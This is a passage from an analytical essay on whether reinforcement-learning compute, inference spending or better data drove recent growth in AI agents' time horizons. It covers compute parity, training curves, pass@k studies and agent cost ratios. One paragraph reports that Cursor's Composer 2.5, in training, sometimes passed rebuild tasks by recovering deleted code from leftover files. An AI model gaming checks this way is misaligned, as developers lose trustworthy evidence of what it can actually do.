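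In that example, post-training rises from 1% of pre-training to 10% although the company uses no more compute for it. A rising RL share is therefore weaker evidence of growing RL compute than it looks. A company can also reach parity between the two stages on a fairly small model and still have room to enlarge both. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to enlarge both stages with GPT-6, because it thought post-training could not keep growing at its recent pace for much more than a year.

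### Whether RL has reached parity

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described AI companies' spending on RL as generally small next to pre-training. A month later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 with a chart showing about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. xAI wrote in the launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times as much compute as before.

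The chart comes from a product launch, is unaudited, and is hard to reconcile with what Musk said at the same event. R&D World reported that he described a tenfold increase in training from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another tenfold increase to Grok 4. Adding an RL stage as large as pre-training only doubles the total, so either Grok 4 also had a much larger pre-training run or Musk was talking about RL alone. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, claimed that Grok 4 used ten times more RL compute than any rival model. If the rivals' pre-training was about as large as xAI's, their RL compute would have been roughly a tenth of their pre-training compute, but Ba had no published figures from them to support his claim.

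Ord judged in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to parity between RL and pre-training compute but had not quite reached it. The public estimates are too inconsistent to check this. If o1 used as much RL compute as R1, then o3 used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ord infers from benchmark results that GPT-5 may have used ten times as much as o3, or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is several times the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP he assumes for pre-training, so OpenAI would already have been well past parity. If Ord's judgement is right, at least one of these estimates must be wrong. The o3 estimate is the most likely to be wrong, because it assumes that o1's RL stage resembled R1's, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did.

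The firmest figures for 2026 come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and trains its own coding models. In February, *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reported that Cursor had scaled RL 20 times further on the same pre-trained model within a few months, and that post-training compute now exceeded the compute used to pre-train that model. A Cursor vice-president said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute for the next version, Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The rest came from Cursor's own training, which included further pre-training on code as well as RL, so the RL share was somewhat below three quarters.

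Cursor's position is unusual because Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so Cursor did not have to pay for the original pre-training. Parity is much easier to reach when a company starts from another company's model than when it trains the largest model it can afford. By contrast, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model for which pre-training still took most of the GPU hours. Post-training, including RL, lasted about nine days, although the developers called its share of compute "non-trivial".

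So xAI probably reached parity in mid-2025, and Cursor passed it by early 2026. The leading companies had good reason to follow. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported in January that major gains were coming from increased RL compute and that AI companies were intent on scaling it. At the earlier pace, a company at a fifth of parity in November 2025 would have reached parity in less than four months. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore probably reached parity during 2026, but no published figure proves it for any of them.

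### What counts as RL compute

Part of the disagreement comes from how people count compute. Pre-training takes about six FLOP per token for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. RL needs more steps, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets out. The model first generates an attempt, which takes two FLOP per parameter per token. In many setups, a reference copy of the model then evaluates the attempt, which takes another two. Training on the attempt takes the usual six, so the total is eight without the reference copy and ten with it.

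Epoch AI estimated that Phi-4-reasoning's RL stage used about 460 million tokens, by multiplying 90 training steps by 64 problems, eight attempts per problem and about 10,000 tokens per attempt. It assumed six FLOP per parameter per token, which gave 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Assuming ten would raise the estimate by two-thirds, but the RL stage would still be tiny.

Converting FLOP into money makes a bigger difference. GPUs rarely run at their theoretical peak speed, and they fall further short when a model generates text one token at a time, which is most of what happens in RL. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed that pre-training achieves 15–35% of peak speed, and that RL achieves 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Taking the middle of each range, a FLOP of RL costs two to seven times as much as a FLOP of pre-training. A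 company that has reached parity in FLOP may therefore be spending several times more on RL than on pre-training, in which case money would have constrained its RL training well before parity.

DeepSeek trained V3 partly on reasoning that R1-series models had produced, but the 5,000 GPU hours do not include the compute used for those models. More generally, Epoch AI notes that when a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller model's total.

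RL compute was growing so fast that even a sevenfold error would shift the end of the catch-up by only about four months. But these uncertainties matter a lot for deciding whether a particular company had reached parity at a particular time.

### How firm the ceiling is

RL compute can grow past parity with pre-training, as Cursor's models show, and become several times larger. A company can also enlarge its final training runs by taking compute from other uses. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. At two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6%. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

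In principle, then, OpenAI could have made its final runs several times larger without buying more chips. But scaling RL takes a great deal of testing, which is one reason Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's decision not to apply its new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Cutting experiments to free compute for longer runs would have been a poor choice. Also, when RL compute grows tenfold every four months, tripling the size of final runs provides only about two months of growth.

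Over several years, the supply of chips limits how fast compute can grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading companies can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10–15% at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would reach one half in roughly three years. Fourfold growth could therefore continue for some time after parity, but it would be another catch-up, limited by how large a share one company could take. None of these rates would allow RL compute to go back to growing a thousandfold a year.

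### Data and algorithms

The accounting shows that reinforcement learning compute grew at a pace that could not last, but not that this growth caused the gains. Epoch AI warns that most of the progress in reasoning models may have come from better data or algorithms, in which case the models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slows.

Grok 4 shows how hard it is to separate these sources. Along with the tenfold increase in compute, xAI reported changes that made its training six times more efficient, and it expanded its checkable training problems from mainly maths and coding to many more fields. If the efficiency gain comes on top of the tenfold increase, the combined effect is like 60 times more compute, and efficiency accounts for more than two-fifths of it on a logarithmic scale. This excludes any contribution from the new training problems. The Nvidia and Microsoft models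 also gained from more than RL compute, since good examples of reasoning allowed them to do well with very little RL.

Efficiency may also improve faster after parity. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, argues that OpenAI had little need to economise on RL compute when it built o1 and o3, because RL was a small part of the cost. Once RL takes up half the budget, every saving is worth much more. The reply also suggests that better algorithms, and above all better and more varied training tasks, have probably raised the returns to RL since then.

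But gains in data and algorithms can be one-off too. A sixfold improvement in efficiency within one generation of models is easier to find when a method is new and unoptimised. Good training problems also run out as models improve, which could stop RL from growing before limits on compute do. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports that the model came to solve most of its training problems during RL, so Cursor had to select and create harder ones as training went on. It used 25 times more synthetic tasks than for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it well enough to pass the original tests. Composer 2.5 sometimes recovered the deleted code from leftover files instead, which Cursor then had to detect.

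Cursor's experience suggests that a developer can create more problems to train on, at least in programming, where tests can check the answers. It is less encouraging for work without such tests. The size of the base model may also limit RL. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot AI thought open models were approaching a limit because developers kept applying better RL to bases of about one trillion parameters. Moonshot raised the total to 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3. If Moonshot is right, RL needs a larger base to keep producing gains, and developers will have to spend more on pre-training just as RL has become expensive.

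I think the compute figures are good evidence that growth in reinforcement learning compute from a small base had to slow by about 2026, but much weaker evidence that growth in time horizons had to slow with it.

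## Training curves: what extra reinforcement learning buys

Compute accounting shows how many more tenfold increases in RL compute companies could afford, but not how much each one improved performance. The earlier estimate that horizons would double about every 158 days after the catch-up assumed that every tenfold increase adds the same gain. If later increases add less, growth would slow further. The best evidence on whether they do comes from training curves, which plot a model's score against the compute spent on training it, although most of these curves measure performance on short maths problems.

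### Two slopes in OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a maths competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100. The points in each chart lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in that kind of compute raised the score by about the same amount.

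Ord compared the two slopes. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%. He treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, which gives roughly:

points from inference = 30 × log₁₀(increase in inference compute)

points from RL = 15 × log₁₀(increase in RL compute)

The two gains are equal when the logarithm of the RL increase is twice the logarithm of the inference increase, so the RL increase must be the square of the inference increase. Matching 100 times more inference compute therefore takes 100², or 10,000, times more RL compute. Ten times more RL compute gives the same gain as √10, or about three, times more inference compute.

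Ord's rule involves some rounding. A gain of 33 points over two tenfold increases in RL compute is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, and at that rate a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times more compute. OpenAI's chart from the o3 launch is closer to the rule. The scores of o1 and then o3 rise from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, or 15.5 points each, which implies a factor of about 7,400.

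Ord also checked the rule against later models. o3, trained with ten times as much RL compute as o1, matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench, which consists of real software bugs, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker support, because Ord estimated that model's RL compute from the same gap in tokens.

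Ord then extends the rule to pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute, and earlier research suggests that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Squaring that gives a millionfold increase in RL compute, which no company could afford once RL takes up half its training budget. Ord calls this an educated guess, and it depends on two uncertain conversions, from pre-training to inference and from inference to RL.

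### How much weight the slopes can bear

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI described the data behind the 10,000-fold figure as thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, Ord had only a few points, and slopes like these often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The missing numbers are the least serious problem, because Ord found a later version of the chart that labels the relative compute and confirms the factor of 100. The small number of points matters more, since a slightly different slope changes the 10,000-fold figure by thousands.

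Epoch AI's main objection is that better algorithms can steepen the curve. In experiments it cites, a training recipe called ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI doubled its own slope, 100 times more RL compute would produce the improvement that Ord thinks takes 10,000 times more. But Epoch AI acknowledges that the experiments used much less compute than o1 and o3.

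Epoch AI agrees with Ord that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve a model's performance on tasks it can already solve with enough inference. But RL also enables models to do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, and Epoch AI gives many of METR's tasks as examples. Ord's exchange rate doesn't apply to those tasks, because no amount of inference could replace the RL. We can therefore learn only a limited amount about time horizons from a slope measured on AIME.

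### Curves that level off

The ScaleRL experiments come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways to do RL. They found that the pass rate R follows an S-curve as compute C increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises.

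In the largest run, a model with eight billion parameters trained for 100,000 GPU-hours on about 53,000 maths problems and was tested on 1,000 problems kept out of training. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the model levelled off near 65%. A power law, the usual curve for pre-training, would have predicted an eventual 100% from the same data.

On the curve fitted to this run (with a C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a B of 1.7), the model made half its total gain in the first 10,900 GPU-hours and had made 98% of it by ten times that amount. Another tenfold increase would add less than 1.5 percentage points. So for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, repeated tenfold increases in compute do not keep adding equal gains.

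OpenAI's o1 and o3 scores kept climbing over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, whereas on the ScaleRL fit, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes only about 13 times more compute. OpenAI has not published enough to explain the difference, but it may have trained on problems with a much wider range of difficulty. It may also have improved the model, the data or the algorithm along the way, in which case its long straight line would be several S-curves joined together, each with a higher ceiling than the last.

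Several changes raised the ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments. The fitted ceilings have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (C_mid) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, eight billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Longer outputs | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger batches of attempts | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Meta's Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

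Longer outputs and larger batches raised the ceiling, but the model approached it more slowly. The larger model overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much RL compute. Before the researchers settled on their final recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many other popular adjustments mostly changed how fast the model reached its ceiling.

This complicates Epoch AI's point about slopes. A new algorithm that raises the performance ceiling increases the total gain available from RL, while one that only makes the curve steeper gives the model the same gain for less compute, so the gains run out sooner. The GRPO recipe in the comparison also became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, so its slope is a poor guide to what a well-tuned version could do.

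Later work also finds limits when the model and the problems stay the same. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how best to divide RL compute. With a larger budget, it was better to let the model make more attempts at each problem, up to a point. They tested as many as 2,048 attempts per problem, but 512 worked better. They argue that such saturation is to be expected without a new base model or new problems.

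### Better pre-training makes RL more productive

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* leaves open how pre-training affects these curves. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studies this in chess, where the researchers could control all the training data. They pre-trained small models on human games, trained them on worked examples of reasoning, then ran RL on puzzles that a program could check. This produced 36 combinations of pre-training and RL.

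Each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to a model's score, and that amount grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. The researchers found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model that they trained on mathematical text. They fitted straight lines because most of their runs were too short to show a ceiling, so the fixed gain per tenfold increase probably describes only the middle of an S-curve.

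If this result holds for the largest models, a company that improves its base model gets more from the next round of RL, even if RL on the old base had stopped helping. RL could then keep contributing after the catch-up, but how much would depend partly on how fast pre-training improves. In the chess experiments, the best split of a fixed budget also shifted towards RL as the budget grew, with RL's share rising from 5% to 32% for one small model.

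The early part of a training curve may not show what shape the full curve will take. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show mathematically that either an S-curve or a straight line can approximate progress during RL. When they used fitted curves to predict performance later in training, the accuracy of the predictions varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

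### Whether RL adds abilities or makes them easier to reach

The ceilings might come from the base model. RL rewards successful attempts, so it may mainly teach a model to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025), a study from Tsinghua University, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem.

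Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary score. Pass@256 also counts problems the model solves only rarely. If RL teaches new abilities, it should raise both. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, pass@1 should rise while pass@256 stays about the same.

The study compared several open models before and after RL on maths, programming and visual problems. With one attempt, the RL-trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters on 2,000 maths problems and tested it as training went on:

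| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a set of 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23 at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Lucky guesses could inflate such counts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare correct answers and found that the base model had usually produced at least one valid solution. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions raised its scores however many attempts it was given.

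### Objections to the Tsinghua study

One objection is that the model seems to have been memorising a small set of problems, which is different from scaling RL with fresh material, as a company would. Over the last 300 steps in the table above, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. The fall in pass@256 also depended on the algorithm. Reinforce++, one of the six tested, left pass@256 about half a point above the base model on all three sets of problems.

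Pass@256 can also fall for reasons other than a lack of new abilities. RL makes a model's attempts more alike, so extra attempts add less. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through RLVR, another name for RL on verifiable tasks. The model learned to solve some problems it couldn't solve at first, but this gain was increasingly offset as it lost the ability to solve others. Pass@256 can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve new problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that the measure ignores reliability, since one success in hundreds of attempts counts as much as success every time.

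*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives one direct counterexample. A model solved none of the problems in one family of programming puzzles, even with 128 attempts each, but solved all of them after RL in several stages. Standard RL struggles in such cases because algorithms like GRPO learn from the difference between better and worse attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from, so the trainer has to reward partial progress or start with easier problems.

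Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both effects. After RL on maths, a model's pass@1024 usually fell on maths benchmarks, but it rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved. They also compared the strategies behind the answers to 240 questions. The RL-trained model used fewer strategies per question, yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. But 16 attempts is a small sample, and a strategy that the base model used 2% of the time would be missing from it about 72% of the time.

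The chess experiments also gave mixed results. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced good moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong moves. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that RL may add new behaviour near the edge of what the base model can do and otherwise makes existing behaviour more reliable. The Tsinghua result probably describes short RL runs on familiar problems fairly well, but it does not establish a limit on RL in general.

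### Why this matters for whether the gains run out

If RL only made existing abilities more reliable, the gains it could get from each base model would be limited. They would run out as the trained model's score on a single attempt approached what the base model could do in many attempts, and further growth would need better pre-training. If RL can add abilities, new problems can keep producing gains for as long as a company can create them and pay for the training.

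Even if RL only makes models more reliable at what they could already sometimes do, the gains could still be large. In the Tsinghua experiments, the trained model's pass@1 on new problems was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 with every algorithm, so much of what the base model could occasionally do was still unreliable after RL. Those models were small and had little training, though, and the leading companies may have already realized far more of their own models' potential.

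Greater reliability can also greatly lengthen time horizons, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. Suppose that an agent fails each step with probability q and can't recover from a mistake. It then has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/q steps, which is about seven steps if q is 10% and 69 if q is 1%. RL that cut q tenfold would therefore lengthen the agent's horizon about tenfold without teaching it any new kind of step.

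On long tasks, a more reliable ability looks almost the same as a new one. The agent with the 10% failure rate would complete a 69-step task about once in 1,400 tries, so it would usually fail all 256 attempts in a pass@256 test. The test would then count the improved agent's success as a new ability, although the original agent could already do every step. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how RL could have produced much of the speed-up even if the Tsinghua researchers are right about what it does.

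### From short maths problems to tasks lasting hours

Gains from RL on maths do not transfer reliably to other work. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Gemma model from Google on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. A company that wants agents to do long software tasks will probably have to train them on such tasks directly. Neither the ScaleRL nor the Tsinghua experiments did this, and both teams leave RL with many rounds of interaction to future work.

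Longer tasks also increase the compute RL needs, because the model has to generate many more tokens before each attempt can be scored. They don't necessarily make the training curve flatter, though. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Hilton and colleagues, which found that longer tasks change the coefficient in the scaling law for RL but not the exponent. On a logarithmic plot, the curve moves to the right and keeps its slope, so the same gain takes more compute, but each tenfold increase in compute still improves performance by as much as before.

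But to keep extending time horizons, companies may have to keep training on longer tasks, which would keep shifting the curve to the right. If the cost of an attempt grows in proportion to the task's length and the number of attempts stays the same, every doubling of task length doubles the cost of RL. A budget that grows fourfold a year would then cover two doublings a year, about the pace of the long-run trend. Progress could be faster if training becomes more efficient or if agents generalise from shorter tasks to longer ones.

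Long tasks may also depend on different abilities from short ones. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep improving a solution over a long session. The abilities associated with a good start differed from those associated with later progress, and models with similar early scores sometimes made very different gains afterward. The study varied working time rather than RL compute, but it is a reason not to predict performance over many hours from short tests. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), larger base models consistently did better after RL on a travel-planning task, and the researchers consider the base model a primary bottleneck. They tested only models of up to seven billion parameters.

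METR's measurements allow a rough estimate of how much RL lengthened time horizons on agent tasks. The horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 to about 110 minutes for o3, or 1.5 doublings in four months. If progress from everything other than RL had continued at the long-run rate of 1.9 doublings a year, it would have accounted for about 0.6 of those doublings, leaving 0.9 for a tenfold increase in RL compute. That is close to the 0.75 doublings per tenfold increase needed for RL to explain the whole speed-up.

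The agreement gives some support to the RL explanation, but it rests on only two models, whose time horizons are imprecisely estimated. The estimate also includes the effect of any other improvement OpenAI made between o1 and o3, and attributes it to RL. A chart of one model's time horizon at different amounts of RL compute would be much better evidence. In November 2025, Ord knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any benchmark other than AIME.

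## Token and cost data: whether spending more per task drove the gains

Reasoning models use more inference compute as well as more RL, so part of the growth in time horizons could have come from spending more on each task. Kwa and colleagues raised this possibility in their original paper, and thought it unclear whether inference compute could grow by many more orders of magnitude within five years.

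### Why spending per task runs out

A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. An agent's cost ratio is its cost on a task divided by a human's cost on the same task. An agent that starts at a thousandth of human cost can use a thousand times more compute per task before hiring a person becomes cheaper. This increase is about ten doublings of the cost ratio and can happen only once.

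In practice the limit comes sooner. At its 50% time horizon, an agent needs two attempts per success on average, so it breaks even with a human at a cost ratio of one half. Somebody also has to check the results. Kwa and colleagues report that scoring agents' solutions to real issues from METR's own code took the code's maintainers 3.5 minutes per attempt and contractors eight. Checking adds little to a task that takes hours, but it could cancel the savings on a five-minute one.

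Some customers will pay more for an agent than for a human, for example because the agent is faster or because they can't find anyone with the right skills. But a time horizon that an agent reaches only at those prices has little effect on most work.

### Two ways to split one model's gain

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to measure how much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users call Sonnet 3.6. He assumed that Anthropic had made the newer model by giving the older one reasoning training.

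Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and drew a straight line through the points. Sonnet 3.6 fell a little below the line. The vertical gap is how much better the newer model does with the same number of tokens. Ord attributes that gap to RL, and the rest of the gain, which comes from moving along the line to longer answers, to inference compute.

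| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest chains of thought had 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers, making each answer about 30 times as expensive. The 92% inference share for OTIS Mock AIME is probably too high, because the older model scored near the bottom of the scale, where a straight line fits badly. But when Ord used an S-curve instead, the RL share was still well below the inference share.

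Two months earlier, Anson Ho and Arden Berg had compared the same two models and credited about half the gain to training and half to extended thinking. Their Epoch AI article, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), measures progress by how much more pre-training compute the older model would have needed to match the newer model's score. They estimated this by fitting an S-curve to the training compute and scores of earlier Claude models. The result was about ten times more compute, although individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about half of this gain on a logarithmic scale with extended thinking switched off, so training and extended thinking were each equivalent to roughly a threefold increase in compute.

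Much of the disagreement is about how to count Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers with extended thinking off, which still used two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor's. Ho and Berg mention this as a problem but still attribute the benefit of those tokens to training, whereas Ord attributes it to inference. The two methods also use different units. A percentage point near the top of an S-curve takes more compute to gain than one in the middle, so the same rise in score can count for more in one method than in the other.

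Both estimates assume that the two Claude models differ only in reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. If the base model also improved in other ways, those improvements would explain part of Ord's gap at equal tokens, and RL would explain even less of it. Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain.

Ord's percentages also depend on the order in which he adds the two sources. He adds RL first, which contributes a few points, and then the extra tokens, which contribute many. If he had given Sonnet 3.6 the extra tokens first, it might have gained very little, because nobody had trained it to use a chain of thought 30 times as long. He would then have attributed most of the gain to RL. Ord accepts that RL taught the model to use the longer reasoning productively. His figures are best read as showing that the gain came with a much higher cost per answer, and they are weaker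 evidence that the extra tokens caused 82% of it.

Whether that spending is a one-off depends on the ratio of the model's cost to a person's, which neither article estimates for these benchmarks. Suppose that Sonnet 3.6 answered a maths problem for a thousandth of what a person would charge. Using 30 times as many tokens at the same price per token would raise the ratio to 3%, and another thirtyfold increase would raise it to 90%. A third would make the model cost 27 times as much as the person.

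### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Short exam questions are a poor guide to the cost of long software tasks, so Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), used METR's data to calculate an "hourly" cost for several agents. This is the cost of a task divided by the time a human would need for it. If an agent costs $20 to run on a task that would take a human two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however quickly the agent finishes.

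METR's total spending on each model doesn't show whether higher spending drove the gains, because METR keeps running an agent until its performance stops improving and sometimes for much longer. Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that shows the time horizon each agent reached at each level of spending. Human labor costs about $120 an hour at any task length. Each agent's time horizon rises steeply with spending at first and then levels off, so its hourly cost falls to a minimum, which Ord calls the sweet spot, and then climbs as the agent approaches its longest horizon.

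| Agent | Hourly cost at a cheap point | Hourly cost near the full horizon | Cost ratio at the two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (its minimum) | $13 | 0.3% and 11% |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) | 11% and 100% |
| o3 | $40 (its minimum) | $350 (90-minute tasks) | 33% and 290% |

The ratios in the last column use Ord's figure of $120 an hour for humans. An agent's apparent cost depends heavily on where one measures it. Grok 4 costs 32 times more per hour at the start of its plateau than at its sweet spot, and METR's published horizons are close to the plateau because METR wants to know the best each model can do.

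GPT-5's figures also show roughly how much a longer horizon costs. A 45-minute task at $13 an hour costs about $10, while a two-hour task at $120 an hour costs $240, which is about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. In this range, spending ten times as much per task roughly doubles the horizon.

At this price, higher spending could in principle explain the whole speed-up. Since 2024 the horizon has gained an extra 2.3 doublings a year, which multiplies task length by about five each year. That would take about 180 times more spending per task, so the ratio of agent cost to human cost would rise about 37-fold in one year and about 1,400-fold in two. An agent that cost 1/1,400 as much as a human at the start of 2024 would have reached human cost by the start of 2026, and the fast growth would then have to end.

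Some of Ord's figures look like the end of such a rise in costs, since GPT-5 already costs as much as a human and o3 costs much more. In his chart, agents with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and near the plateau. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that METR's trend depends partly on growth in inference compute that can't continue.

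But Ord's chart doesn't show costs over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 came out about a year apart, and both cost 40 cents an hour at their sweet spots. The most expensive agents are all from OpenAI, and METR had estimated their prices from o1's. Their high costs puzzled Ord, who thought the true costs might be several times lower. In a later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars, OpenAI's models are closer to the others, although longer horizons still go with more tokens.

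The plateaus are uncertain too. Some agents don't submit an answer until their budget has almost run out, so a curve can look flat while the agent is still making progress. Ord has acknowledged that his subset of METR's data gives reason to ask the question but isn't enough to settle it.

METR researcher David Rein had a different impression of the costs. In AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a January podcast interview, he described agents that reason at length before each of 10 to 50 actions. He said running them was still much cheaper than paying people, although he didn't have exact figures. He expected very long tasks to become expensive eventually, and thought METR would then need to report cost alongside success rates.

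### Longer tasks and higher cost ratios

An agent's spending per task can also rise simply because it is doing more work:

agent's cost = cost ratio × human hourly wage × task length in hours

At METR's fast rate, the tasks at the frontier become 17 times longer in a year. If the ratio of an agent's cost to a human's stayed the same, both would cost 17 times as much per task by the end of that year. Spending per task could keep rising this way without the agent's cost catching up with the human's.

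Ryan Greenblatt drew this distinction in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from a non-profit that studies AI safety. He reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from a higher cost ratio. An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that a human costs $120 an hour, and that an existing agent can do one-hour tasks for $6, a cost ratio of 5%. Two new agents both extend the horizon to four hours:

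| Agent | Horizon | Agent's cost | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing agent | 1 hour | $6 | $120 | 5% |
| New agent A | 4 hours | $24 | $480 | 5% |
| New agent B | 4 hours | $240 | $480 | 50% |

Both new agents cost more per task than the old one. If agent A's developer achieves the same improvement again, its next model will do 16-hour tasks for $96, which is still 5% of the $1,920 a person would charge. If agent B's developer repeats its improvement, its next model will do those tasks for $9,600, five times as much as a person. So only agent A's route to longer horizons can be repeated while keeping the agent cheaper than a person.

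Greenblatt expects an agent's cost to grow in proportion to task length up to a certain point, as a human's does. Beyond that point, he expects extra spending to extend the horizon much less. He suggests that an agent might need eight times more compute to double its horizon on tasks with easily checked answers. He thinks a more capable model mainly extends the cheap range where cost grows in proportion to task length, and suspects that most progress in 2025 came from this. He makes an exception for the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where developers probably found ways to use far more compute relative to human cost. He had no cost data and drew his charts with made-up numbers to illustrate his expectations.

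Ord had already described the same test. If horizons and costs both triple every year, he wrote, agents stay as competitive with humans as they were, and the problem arises only if costs grow faster than horizons. He and Greenblatt therefore agree on what would count as a one-off gain but disagree about the facts.

Growth in tokens alone doesn't show whether higher spending per task drove the gains. Ord notes that agents now generate about 100,000 times more tokens per task than seven years ago. But over roughly the same period, the time horizon grew several thousandfold, from two seconds to a few hours. Even if agents had used a constant number of tokens per minute of human work, longer tasks would account for about three quarters of the increase in tokens on a logarithmic scale.

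### Cost ratios at successive horizons

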